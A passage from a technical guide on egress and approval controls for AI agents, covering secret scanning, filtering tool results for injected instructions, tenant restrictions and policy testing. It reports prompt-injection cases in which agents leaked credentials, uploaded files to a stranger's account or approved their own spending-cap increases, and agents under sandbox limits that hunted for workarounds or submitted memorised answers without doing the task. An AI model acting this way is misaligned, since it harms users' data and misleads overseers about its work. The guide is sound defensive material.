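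*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation if it can't. *Trident* lists every argument, marks whether each value came from a trusted source, and lets the user inspect the complete request. It doesn't ask the user to approve requests that break its basic policy, so nobody can approve one by accident.

### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

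Requiring approval doesn't protect the user if the agent can approve its own request. Circle confirms a change to a spending cap by emailing a code to the address for the agent's session. This works if only a person can read the mailbox, but many people let an agent read their email. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports an experiment at Cornell Tech and Yale in which most of the models tested raised a user's spending cap when they could read codes sent to the user's email.

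The same applies to a Slack button if the agent has the reviewer's Slack token, and to a dashboard if the agent controls a browser where the reviewer is signed in. The defender should therefore keep the approval page off the agent's allowlist, give the agent its own chat account that can't approve requests, and have reviewers confirm on a device that the agent can't use. The settings that determine which requests require approval need the same protection.

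### Making deletions reversible instead

For deletions, a delay is a better default than approval. Railway waits 48 hours before making a deletion permanent, so nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. For deletions in the dashboard, it also emailed the customer a link for restoring the volume. If the delay had applied to the API in April, the user could have restored the data as soon as the database turned out to be empty. A delay also doesn't interrupt anyone, and it covers scripts and people as well as agents.

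Claude Code's model reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them afterwards with version control.

But a reversible deletion still takes the service offline until someone restores the data, and the data is lost if nobody notices in time. A volume that holds last year's accounts could be gone for months before anyone looks for it. The delay also doesn't help with a payment, an email or a leaked password. Approval is worth requiring in those cases, and for deletions where even an hour without the data would do serious harm.

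If a provider deletes objects immediately, the company can add its own delay. The proxy blocks the agent's delete requests but lets it add a label such as `delete-after-7-days`. A scheduled job then deletes the labelled objects after seven days, using a credential that the agent can't reach. Before each deletion, the job should send a list of the objects to someone who would notice if the production database were on it. The company pays for the extra week of storage.

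## Filtering the content of permitted requests

An operation-level rule can admit a request without regard to the text inside it. Suppose an agent that may open issues in acme/website reports a failed deployment and pastes in a line from the log:

```
POST /repos/acme/website/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com

{"title": "Deployment fails",
 "body": "Cannot connect to
          postgres://app:<password>@db.acme.example/bookings"}
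```

The request's host, operation and repository are all correct, but if the repository is public, anyone can now read the database password. Content filtering can catch this by scanning the request body for secrets. It wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because that request's body contained no secret.

Agents make such mistakes even without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) tested three models on 12 ordinary tasks. In one, the agent looked up vulnerabilities in a database and described them in public security issues. The models met 97–100% of the criteria for completing this task correctly, but only 10% of the runs avoided every data-handling mistake the researchers checked for. That figure is rough because each model had only ten runs per task in each test environment. The agents were generally careful with passwords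 and API keys. They tended to leak information when a user pressed them for it, or when its sensitivity depended on who would read it, as with customers' details in a public summary. A secret scanner is much better at finding passwords and keys than at finding customers' details.

### Patterns, known values and encodings

Many API keys have a recognisable format. For example, one common type of AWS key identifier begins with `AKIA`, followed by 16 capital letters and digits, so a short pattern can find it. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with 134 rules of this type. Another 52 rules also require the provider's name nearby, because the value alone could be any random string. Providers introduce new formats, so the patterns must be updated. GitHub added 37 detectors in one month, according to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*.

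A scanner can look for keys without a known format by measuring how unpredictable each string is. SecretSifter uses Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up by each character. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5. A typical Git commit hash also exceeds this, so the entropy check alone would flag a lot of harmless traffic to GitHub.

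If the defender knows the secrets, the checkpoint can search requests for their exact values. Torassa's VT-Agent-Firewall, which checks agents' tool calls, has done this since version 0.4.0. The administrator lists the files that contain secrets, and the firewall searches every request for their values (Torassa, 2026, *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env*). A long random key is very unlikely to appear in a request by accident, so this causes few false alarms. Short values such as `admin` would cause many, so the search should exclude them. The checkpoint also needs access to the secrets, so the team has to protect the checkpoint as carefully as a proxy that injects credentials.

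A search for a secret's original text can miss an encoded copy, so VT-Agent-Firewall also searches for each value in percent-encoded, hexadecimal and base64 form. Unlike the other two, base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the same key can appear in three different forms, depending on where it starts in the text. The checkpoint has to search for all three or decode the whole field first.

With credential injection, the scan should run before the proxy adds the real token. Otherwise, every legitimate request would trigger an alarm.

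### What scanners find and miss

Gorijala tested nine scanners with their default settings on 198 values from one organization's web applications:

| Scanner | Values found | Findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 79.8% | 86.8% |
| TruffleHog | 35.9% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 31.8% | 4.3% |

SecretFinder produced 1,402 false alarms. The comparison favours SecretSifter, because Gorijala developed it and knew which types of credential the organization used. Of the 198 values, 37 were encrypted settings that no other scanner recognised by default, and 40 were identifiers that aren't secret on their own. When Gorijala added six rules to some of the other scanners, the best of them did about as well as SecretSifter on the unencrypted values. A defender can likewise add rules for the credentials that the agent could reach.

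A scanner can also miss a key because of the characters around it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed generated keys in different contexts and found that in one common position in code, the scanner Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it normally detects. A defender should therefore test the scanner with dummy keys wherever the agent's requests might contain a key, such as in a JSON field, in a URL and in the middle of a sentence.

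Mishra also ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of real code, which produced between 0.034 and 0.233 findings per 1,000 lines. All ten findings of the scanner with the lowest rate were false alarms. Six were a sample database address in documentation, and three were passwords in examples. An agent that writes documentation will produce similar text. The scanner with the lowest rate on real code had the most false alarms on Mishra's invented test data, so a test on invented data may not predict how a scanner performs on real traffic.

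Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested filters that check the text a model generates. On 1,000 harmless prompts, the false alarm rate was 8% for a search for parts of known secrets, 11% for a search that tolerated small differences, and 18% for LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text. The study did not cover credentials in the arguments of tool calls.

None of the three studies tested scanners on API requests from working agents, and Mishra, like Gorijala, developed one of the tools in the comparison. A team therefore has to measure the rates on its own traffic.

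### False alarms at 10,000 requests a day

Even a low false-alarm rate causes a lot of work if leaks are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a day, two of them contain a secret, and the scanner catches 90% of such requests. The false-alarm rates in the table are also assumed.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per day | Real leaks caught per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
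| 8% | 800 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.8 | 64% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer would look at about 57 alarms for each real leak. On a test set with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings, 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Published results often come from such balanced sets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.985 for a language model on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. That score shows that the model can distinguish secrets from harmless strings, but not what share of its alarms would be real in an agent's traffic.

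The team can reduce the number of false alarms by running the pattern scan on fewer requests. If only 500 of the 10,000 daily requests write text that other people can read, scanning only those would raise about five false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 1%. Exact matching is precise enough to run on every request, including reads, since a URL can also contain a secret.

The checkpoint can also refuse a flagged request automatically and return an error that identifies what to remove. Since August 2025, GitHub's hosted MCP server has scanned the inputs of tool calls in public repositories and returned "clear, agent-usable responses" when it blocks one, according to GitHub (2025). GitHub's documentation says the protection covers actions such as creating an issue, and includes private repositories with GitHub Advanced Security. A user can bypass a block, so the agent shouldn't have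 access to the browser session or account that can do this. GitHub describes the filter only for its MCP server, so an agent that files issues through the REST API needs a separate filter.

GitHub (2026) also offers a tool that scans code for secrets before a commit. It helps a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but someone has to start the scan, so it can't replace a check at the proxy.

### Scanning responses for instructions

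A checkpoint can also scan the responses to an agent's requests. When an agent reads an issue, the checkpoint can look for text that seems to be addressed to the agent, such as an order to ignore its task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends inspecting tool results as strictly as web pages, before they reach the model. Once a malicious result has steered the agent, the log may not reveal the attack, because it shows only a successful, authorised API call. A small, fast model can do the inspection.

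Anthropic calls this an imperfect defence and gives no detection rate for it, but does report how well the main model resists injected instructions on its own. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The higher rate matters for an agent that triages public issues, because anyone can open 100 issues.

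False alarms are a problem here too. An article about prompt injection will probably contain phrases that the filter looks for, and so will a bug report about the filter. If the checkpoint refuses the whole response, one suspicious issue could stop the agent from listing any issues, and an attacker could use this to halt the triage. It's better to replace the suspicious text with a notice and pass on the rest. The checkpoint can also withdraw the agent's write access until the session ends, which limits the damage if the filter missed something else in the same response.

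### Data that a filter can't recognise

A filter can miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased, encrypted or split between requests. Grith's *DLP gate*, the manual for one such filter, acknowledges that the filter can't read data the agent encrypted before sending, and that it scans each part of a split transmission separately.

Limits on the form and amount of data can help. *Egress Control for AI Agents* suggests looking for encoded blocks in fields that should contain a sentence, and stopping a call that normally carries 200 characters if it carries 200 kilobytes. A checkpoint can also add up the data sent during a session. Chauhan and Revankar found that a running score caught slow leaks that checks on single messages missed, but they tested it on only 50 synthetic conversations.

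Another option is to restrict an agent based on what it has read. VT-Agent-Firewall cuts off the network for the rest of the session if an agent touches a protected file. This works even if the agent disguises the file's contents, but it also stops an agent that had a good reason to open the file.

A defender can also plant fake credentials, called honeytokens or canaries, and refuse any request that contains one. No legitimate request should include them, so false alarms are rare. Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for the chance of catching an attacker who takes one credential at random:

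P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of fake credentials, m is the number of real ones, and β is the chance that the filter misses a fake one. With four fake keys, one real key and an assumed miss rate of 10%, P is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The formula assumes that an attacker can't tell the fake keys from the real one. If the agent's configuration shows which key works, the attacker can choose that one.

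Some confidential information has no recognisable form. In another task from Baek and colleagues, an agent had to send a meeting summary to a partner company and leave out a note about whether to sue that company. No pattern for keys or card numbers would match such a note. A second model could compare the draft with a written policy, but it can make mistakes. Narrow questions are easier for it to answer. Baek and colleagues asked their model judge whether an email contained an API key, for example, instead of whether it contained anything sensitive.

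A content filter has to read the body of every request it covers, whereas an operation-level rule needs the body only when the API names the operation there. Filtering may therefore require TLS interception for hosts that could otherwise stay in pass-through mode. Scanning can also delay responses. Cloudflare's filter for calls to language models waits for the end of a streamed response before it starts scanning, so the user can't read the answer as the model writes it. The filter also creates a security risk if it logs the secrets it finds. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends logging a hash and the size of each body by default, and keeping the full text only for blocked requests or a deliberate investigation. It's safer to mask the secret even when logging a blocked request.

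### The right service but the wrong account

A request can go to a permitted host and perform a permitted operation but use someone else's credential, which sends the data to a stranger's workspace. In a case that Anthropic confirmed in 2026, hidden instructions led its Cowork agent to upload a user's files to another person's account through Anthropic's API. The agent can't work without that API, so the allowlist had to include it.

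Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and forwards only those with the session's own token. Other teams can apply the same rule at an egress proxy. If the proxy injects the credential, it should also remove or refuse any credential the agent supplies. The proxy has to check every place where the service accepts a credential, including headers, cookies and query parameters.

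Some services can enforce the choice of account themselves. The proxy adds a header that lists the permitted organizations, and the service refuses everyone else. For Claude, the header looks like this:

```
anthropic-allowed-org-ids: <the company's organization ID>
```

According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the restrictions cover API keys and OAuth tokens as well as use in a browser or the desktop app. The proxy adds a header listing the allowed organizations, and a request from any other organization gets a 403 error. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header, and it should overwrite any existing value, because otherwise the agent could supply its own list.

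GitHub's header can list up to 20 enterprises (*Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises*, 2025), but only those that manage their users' accounts. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) also gives a header for ChatGPT workspaces. Cloudflare's *Tenant control* lists Microsoft 365, Slack and Dropbox among the services that support such headers, but notes that others don't. For those others, the proxy has to check the credential itself. That check is also stricter, since a header for the whole organization would still admit another employee's token.

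Data can leave the company even when an agent uses the company's own account. An agent with a token for the company's GitHub account may be able to comment on a stranger's public repository, so the policy also needs a rule on the repository's owner and name. For cloud storage, the equivalent rule names the exact bucket (storage container).

### Removing the secret or the way out

Some security practitioners think scanning is the wrong approach. *Network egress control* (2026), by the consultancy Stride, argues that an agent's secrets can't leak if the data has no way out. Its design relies on a destination allowlist and omits detection because, in Stride's view, a language model can't reliably recognise a malicious instruction. Anthropic points out that credentials can instead be kept out of the sandbox, so that they can't leak from it.

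An internal test at Anthropic supports both arguments. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent a user's credentials to an outside server because the user had pasted in a prompt containing instructions to do so. A filter for suspicious instructions had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking unknown servers or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leaks without any need to judge intent.

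This argument is convincing for credentials, because credential injection keeps most of them out of the agent's reach and doesn't depend on recognising a leak. Removing the routes by which data can leave is harder. An agent that files bug reports needs the issue tracker on its allowlist, so data can still leave through the tracker's text fields. A support agent has to read customers' records and write to customers, so neither its access to private data nor its route for sending data out can be removed completely.

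Both can often be narrowed, though. The support agent can have access to only the record of the customer it's writing to. An agent that triages public issues can work with a token that reads only the public repository, so it has no private code to leak. For the security issues in Baek and colleagues' test, the agent could write its drafts in a private repository, and a person could publish them after removing the internal details. A content filter on the published text is still useful, because the person may overlook a password in a long log.

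## Testing a policy, releasing it and keeping it current

A new policy usually refuses some requests that the agent needs and permits some that nobody meant to permit. The agent's failures will reveal the first kind of mistake, but the team has to look for the second deliberately. A release can go as follows:

1. Load the policy in audit mode and run the agent on its usual tasks.
2. Review every request that the policy would have refused, and correct the rules.
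3. Write tests, including requests that the policy must refuse.
4. Switch to enforcement and run the tests.
5. Watch the refusals.
6. Revise the policy, and repeat the tests whenever it changes.

### Audit mode in practice

When a team builds its inventory, it has to read the whole log. With a finished policy in audit mode, it can start with the requests that no rule permits. For an agent that triages GitHub issues, a week's summary might look like this (the figures are invented):

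```
would deny  POST   /repos/acme/website/issues/{n}/labels   31
would deny  POST   /graphql                                 9
would deny  PATCH  /repos/acme/website/issues/{n}           2
```

The agent's job includes adding labels, so the first line points to a missing or mistyped rule. The second suggests that one of the agent's tools uses GraphQL, and the team can either switch that tool to REST or write rules for its operations. For the third, the team needs to read the two request bodies. If the agent was closing issues, which isn't part of its job, the rules are right and the refusal should stand.

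In audit mode the agent actually closes those two issues, so these runs need test data, as the recording for the inventory did. NVIDIA nevertheless recommends starting in audit mode on one page, and on another it recommends enforcing from the first connection and adding rules as refusals appear in the log. The two recommendations are compatible because OpenShell always refuses connections to unlisted hosts, and its audit mode covers only the rules on requests. Each endpoint has its own setting, so a team can enforce the rules for its cloud provider from the start and keep GitHub in audit mode for a week.

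An audit log also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because in audit mode the request succeeds and the agent moves on. Once the policy is enforced, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, and those requests appear in the log only then.

### Requests that must pass and requests that must fail

A restriction can be inactive without producing an error. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* describes a Linux service setting that was supposed to cut off the network but let everything through. In *Avalon-M1*, a sandbox for the programs under test failed to start, and the grading code silently ran them without it. A deny pattern that is missing one segment also fails without an error. Such faults show up only when a request that should be blocked succeeds.

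Testing permitted requests matters too. InsiderLLM also tried a firewall rule that was meant to restrict only the agent but interfered with every other user's connections.

The following tests are for the triage agent, which may read issues in acme/website, add labels and post comments.

| Request | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /repos/acme/website/issues/42` | Permitted | The policy has no rule for reading issues |
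| `GET /search/issues?q=repo:acme/website+login` | Permitted | All the read rules begin with `/repos/` |
| `POST /repos/acme/website/issues/999999/labels` | Permitted | The pattern has the wrong number of segments |
| `POST /repos/acme/website/issues/999999/comments` | Permitted | The policy covers labels but not comments |
| `PATCH /repos/acme/website/issues/999999` | Refused | A rule permits every method on issues |
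| `DELETE /repos/acme/website/labels/policy-test` | Refused | A rule covers the whole repository |
| `POST /repos/acme/docs/issues/999999/comments` | Refused | A wildcard stands in for the repository's name |
| `POST /graphql` with the mutation `closeIssue` and an invalid ID | Refused | A rule permits POST on the whole host |

Issue 999999 and the label `policy-test` don't exist, so a request that gets through by mistake changes nothing. If the proxy forwards one of these REST writes, GitHub should return a "not found" error. For the two permitted writes, that error counts as a pass. The team still needs one complete run in a test repository to check that the token works.

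The test script has to check whether OpenShell or GitHub refused the request, because GitHub can also return a 403 error, for instance when the token lacks a permission. A script that checked only the status code would then pass the test even though the policy had let the request through, and the same request could succeed once someone gave the agent a broader token. The script can look for the code `policy_denied`, which OpenShell includes in its refusals, or check the proxy's log.

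The expected results should come from the inventory instead of the policy. The triage agent may use only seven labels, so a ninth test could try to add a label outside that set. OpenShell would forward the request, because its REST rules don't read the body. A tester who derived the tests from those rules would miss this case. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, tests an agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform and marks each check PASS, FAIL or GAP. GAP would be a good mark for the label test until the team adds a checkpoint that can read the list of labels.

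Two more tests check that the network around the policy blocks requests to unlisted hosts and direct connections that ignore the proxy settings. Microsoft's *Control egress* advises running such tests from inside the sandbox, after the new policy has had time to take effect, since a test that runs too early checks the old policy. Its sample script waits ten seconds.

*Permission Denied* ran tests of both kinds before every trial and also tried to get around the restrictions. If a required test failed, it discarded the sandbox and started a new one. The eight requests above take seconds, so a team can run them each time it starts an agent.

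### Changing a policy while the agent runs

Loading a stricter policy doesn't always restrict connections that are already open. When the rules for an inspected HTTP endpoint change, OpenShell closes the existing connections before it forwards another request, according to NVIDIA. Most clients reconnect automatically and then fall under the new rules. WebSocket connections, database connections, streamed responses and anything under `tls: skip` continue as before, so they may require restarting the agent during an incident. Closing every old connection, as *Avalon-M1*'s proxy does, is safer but interrupts legitimate work.

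Queued work can cause a similar problem. One of the practitioners Wiggers quotes proposes testing for it by revoking an agent's access while a second agent working for it has a tool call in the queue, then checking that the call had no effect. A team that runs several agents should try this before it actually needs to revoke access.

An update should also be *atomic*, so that either all of it takes effect or none of it does. Suppose a team replaces a broad rule with two narrow ones in separate steps. If it removes the old rule first, the agent's requests fail until the new rules are added. If it adds the new rules first and the removal fails, the broad rule stays in force. OpenShell treats all the changes in one `policy update` command as a single batch and rejects them all if any is invalid. The option `--dry-run` shows the merged policy without loading it, and `--wait` reports whether the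 sandbox has loaded it. A deployment script should stop if the `--wait` check fails or times out, because the old policy may still be active.

For larger changes, the administrator downloads the policy, edits it and uploads a full replacement. The upload could erase a rule that a colleague added in the meantime, so a team with several administrators should keep the master copy under version control and load it from there.

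The agent must not be able to change the deployed copy of the policy. If the policy is in a repository the agent can push to, an automatic deployment could load the agent's own edit. The agent must also not be able to change the administrator's credentials or the test file. It also helps to let anyone on call tighten the policy at once, but require a second person's review to loosen it.

### Twelve coding agents under a strict policy

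*Permission Denied*, from August 2026, measured how much restrictions cost an agent. The researchers gave 12 coding agents, each a model with its own agent program, 89 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

- **Control:** the agent had administrator (root) rights and open internet access.
- **Non-root:** it ran as an ordinary user.
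- **Strict:** it could also reach only the 205 domains on the allowlist and write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and it had no way to regain administrator rights.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. They met them as ordinary errors, such as a bare 403 for a blocked domain.

Under the strict policy, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents are unreliable.

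Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy, six because they required writing to a protected folder and one because its data was on a blocked host. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

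Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The allowlist, the read-only folders and the tighter limits on privileges together account for the remaining 1.8. That last loss is small, given that the researchers deliberately didn't fit the allowlist to the tasks. It contained only nine of the 30 domains used in the reference solutions. For all but one task, a permitted host had a substitute for whatever was missing.

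Operation-level rules may hinder agents more than destination rules do, because an agent often has no other way to make a refused write. If a proxy blocks the triage agent from adding a label, the agent can't add it through another host. *Permission Denied* tested no rules on methods, paths or operations, and it measured only how much the restrictions hindered agents, not how well they would stop an attack.

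The researchers could predict which tasks agents would fail more often by running each task's reference solution under the strict policy. On the 50 tasks where the solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 where it broke and the researchers had to write another, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team can run the same test with a script that does the agent's job in the usual way. If the script fails under the new policy, the agent will probably need more time and money, even if it succeeds.

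### How the agents responded to refusals

The agents rarely gave up. In a closer study of two tasks, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each under the strict policy, and the median cost roughly tripled. Almost all the increase came from workarounds, such as building a program from source because the agent couldn't install it. In another task, most agents failed to download a statistics package from its usual site and tried one mirror after another until they found it in a permitted repository.

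The agents also repeated requests. Runs in which an agent tried to reach a blocked domain averaged 10.5 network refusals, and one had 171. About 62% of the network refusals were for a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. By contrast, the agents never repeated an action after an error that looked final, such as "read-only file system".

The comparison doesn't show that clearer errors would end the retries. Package installers retry downloads automatically, and the logs don't show whether the installer or the agent initiated a retry. Agents also have different options when writing files than when downloading them. Still, a clear message is worth providing because it takes almost no effort.

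A refusal should also tell the agent to report what it couldn't do, because the agent may otherwise give an answer without doing the work. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset on a blocked host, and in 13 runs agents submitted the exact answer anyway. The researchers examined one of these runs and found no successful download or count, so the model had probably memorised the number. The grading program accepted the answer. An agent that can't read a customer's record might likewise fill in a plausible value, and a reader of its report wouldn't know.

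### What a refusal message should contain

A useful message says that the policy refused the request, so that the agent doesn't try to repair its token or wait for the server to recover. It names the part that broke a rule and says whether trying again could help. It then gives the agent something permitted to do. For the triage agent, it could look like this (the format is invented):

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden

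{"error": "policy_denied",
 "request": "PATCH /repos/acme/website/issues/42",
 "reason": "This agent may not edit or close issues.",
 "retry": "The same request will fail again.",
 "next_step": "Suggest the change in a comment, and say in your
               final report that you did not make it."}
```

An attacker who controls the agent could use such detail to map the policy. This message reveals little, since it mostly repeats the agent's request. It shouldn't list the names of other repositories or the operations permitted elsewhere.

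OpenShell can also let the agent ask for a new rule. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the procedure, which is off by default. When OpenShell refuses a call, it tells the agent which rule is missing and gives it a local address where it can propose one. A developer reviews the proposal from outside the sandbox. If the developer approves it, the agent waits until the new rule is active and then retries the call once. If the developer rejects it, the agent receives the reason, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", and can propose a narrower rule.

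The developer should judge the proposed rule rather than the agent's explanation, because a manipulated agent can write a convincing case for a dangerous rule. Proposals can cover hosts, methods and paths, but a person has to write the rules for GraphQL operations. The feature suits a new agent whose needs are still unclear. Once the agent's work is routine, frequent proposals would tire the reviewer just as other approval prompts do.

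### When the API changes

A policy that was right in January can be wrong in June, even if nobody has touched it. The effect of a change in the API depends on whether the policy lists what it permits or what it forbids:

| Change in the API | Allowlist of operations | Denylist of operations |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless operation is new | Refused until someone adds it | Permitted |
| A dangerous operation is new | Refused | Permitted until someone adds it |
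| An operation the agent needs has a new name | The agent's work fails | The work continues |
| A forbidden operation has a new name | Refused | Permitted, and the old rule no longer matches anything |
| A permitted operation has a new effect | Permitted | Permitted |

The allowlist's failures can come at a bad time. If a provider renames a root field on a Friday evening, an agent that adds domains for customers could stop working until Monday. But these failures are easier to notice than the gaps in a denylist, and one new line in the policy fixes them. The allowlist is therefore the better choice for an agent with valuable credentials, provided that someone is available to repair it. Its wildcards need as much scrutiny as a denylist, because a rule for `/repos/acme/docs/**` also covers every operation that GitHub adds below that path.

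Neither list catches the last case in the table. If a provider changes a harmless-looking update call so that it can also transfer an object to another owner, every rule that permits the call now permits the transfer. Someone has to read the provider's announcements, at least for changes to the few write calls the agent is allowed to make.

A script can do most of the other checks. Once a week, it downloads the API's published description or GraphQL schema, compares it with the previous copy and reports:

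- new operations that an existing allow rule already covers
- allow rules that match no operation, usually because of a renamed field or path
- deny rules that match no operation

The last check would have caught the short patterns in NVIDIA's sample policy. The script can't report operations that the provider hasn't documented. For an MCP server, it can compare the list of tools and their arguments.

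Updates inside the sandbox can cause refusals as well. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program the first time it uses the network, and refuses its connections if the file later changes. After a deliberate update of curl, for example, the administrator has to restart the sandbox runtime. Someone who doesn't know this might try to fix the refusals by loosening the rules.

### Exceptions that pile up

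Most policies grow looser over time because people complain about refusals but not about unnecessary permissions. In OpenShell, an endpoint that an operator approves stays in the running policy until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends approvals for exploratory work and an entry in the policy file for anything the agent needs regularly.

Recreating the sandbox from the reviewed file every week or two removes forgotten approvals. If the agent then fails, the team learns which exception it needed. Each exception in the file should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If an allow rule hasn't matched a request for three months, the team can check that it doesn't serve a yearly job and then remove it. If a deny rule has never matched, it may be broken, or the agent may never have tried the operation. The team can only find out which by sending a request that the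 rule should block.

### Signs that a policy is failing

An absence of refusals may mean that the agent attempts nothing forbidden, that the rules allow too much or that the checkpoint is switched off. The team can check by sending one forbidden but harmless request every hour and raising an alarm if the log doesn't record its refusal. A sudden drop in refusals after an update is worth investigating for the same reasons.

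Repeated refusals of one call usually point to a missing rule or a stuck agent. The number of sessions in which the call was refused is a better measure than the total number of refusals, because a single session can produce dozens. Forty refusals in one session suggest a loop, which is a reason to stop that agent, but forty refusals spread across forty sessions suggest that the task needs an operation the policy doesn't permit.

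**More wildcards** mean that people are widening rules to stop complaints. The weekly script can count how many of the API's documented operations the policy permits, which is a better measure than the number of asterisks because one asterisk can allow more operations than ten others. The triage agent needs eight of GitHub's 1,206 operations. If the count has risen to 300 by the summer and the agent still does the same job, someone should rewrite the rules from the inventory.

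**Rising costs** can be a sign of a problem that doesn't show up in the success rate. In *Permission Denied*, successful runs used 26% more tokens under the strict policy than successful runs of the same tasks without restrictions. If an agent's bill jumps after a policy change, its logs may show it spending most of its time on workarounds for a blocked request that the team could safely permit.
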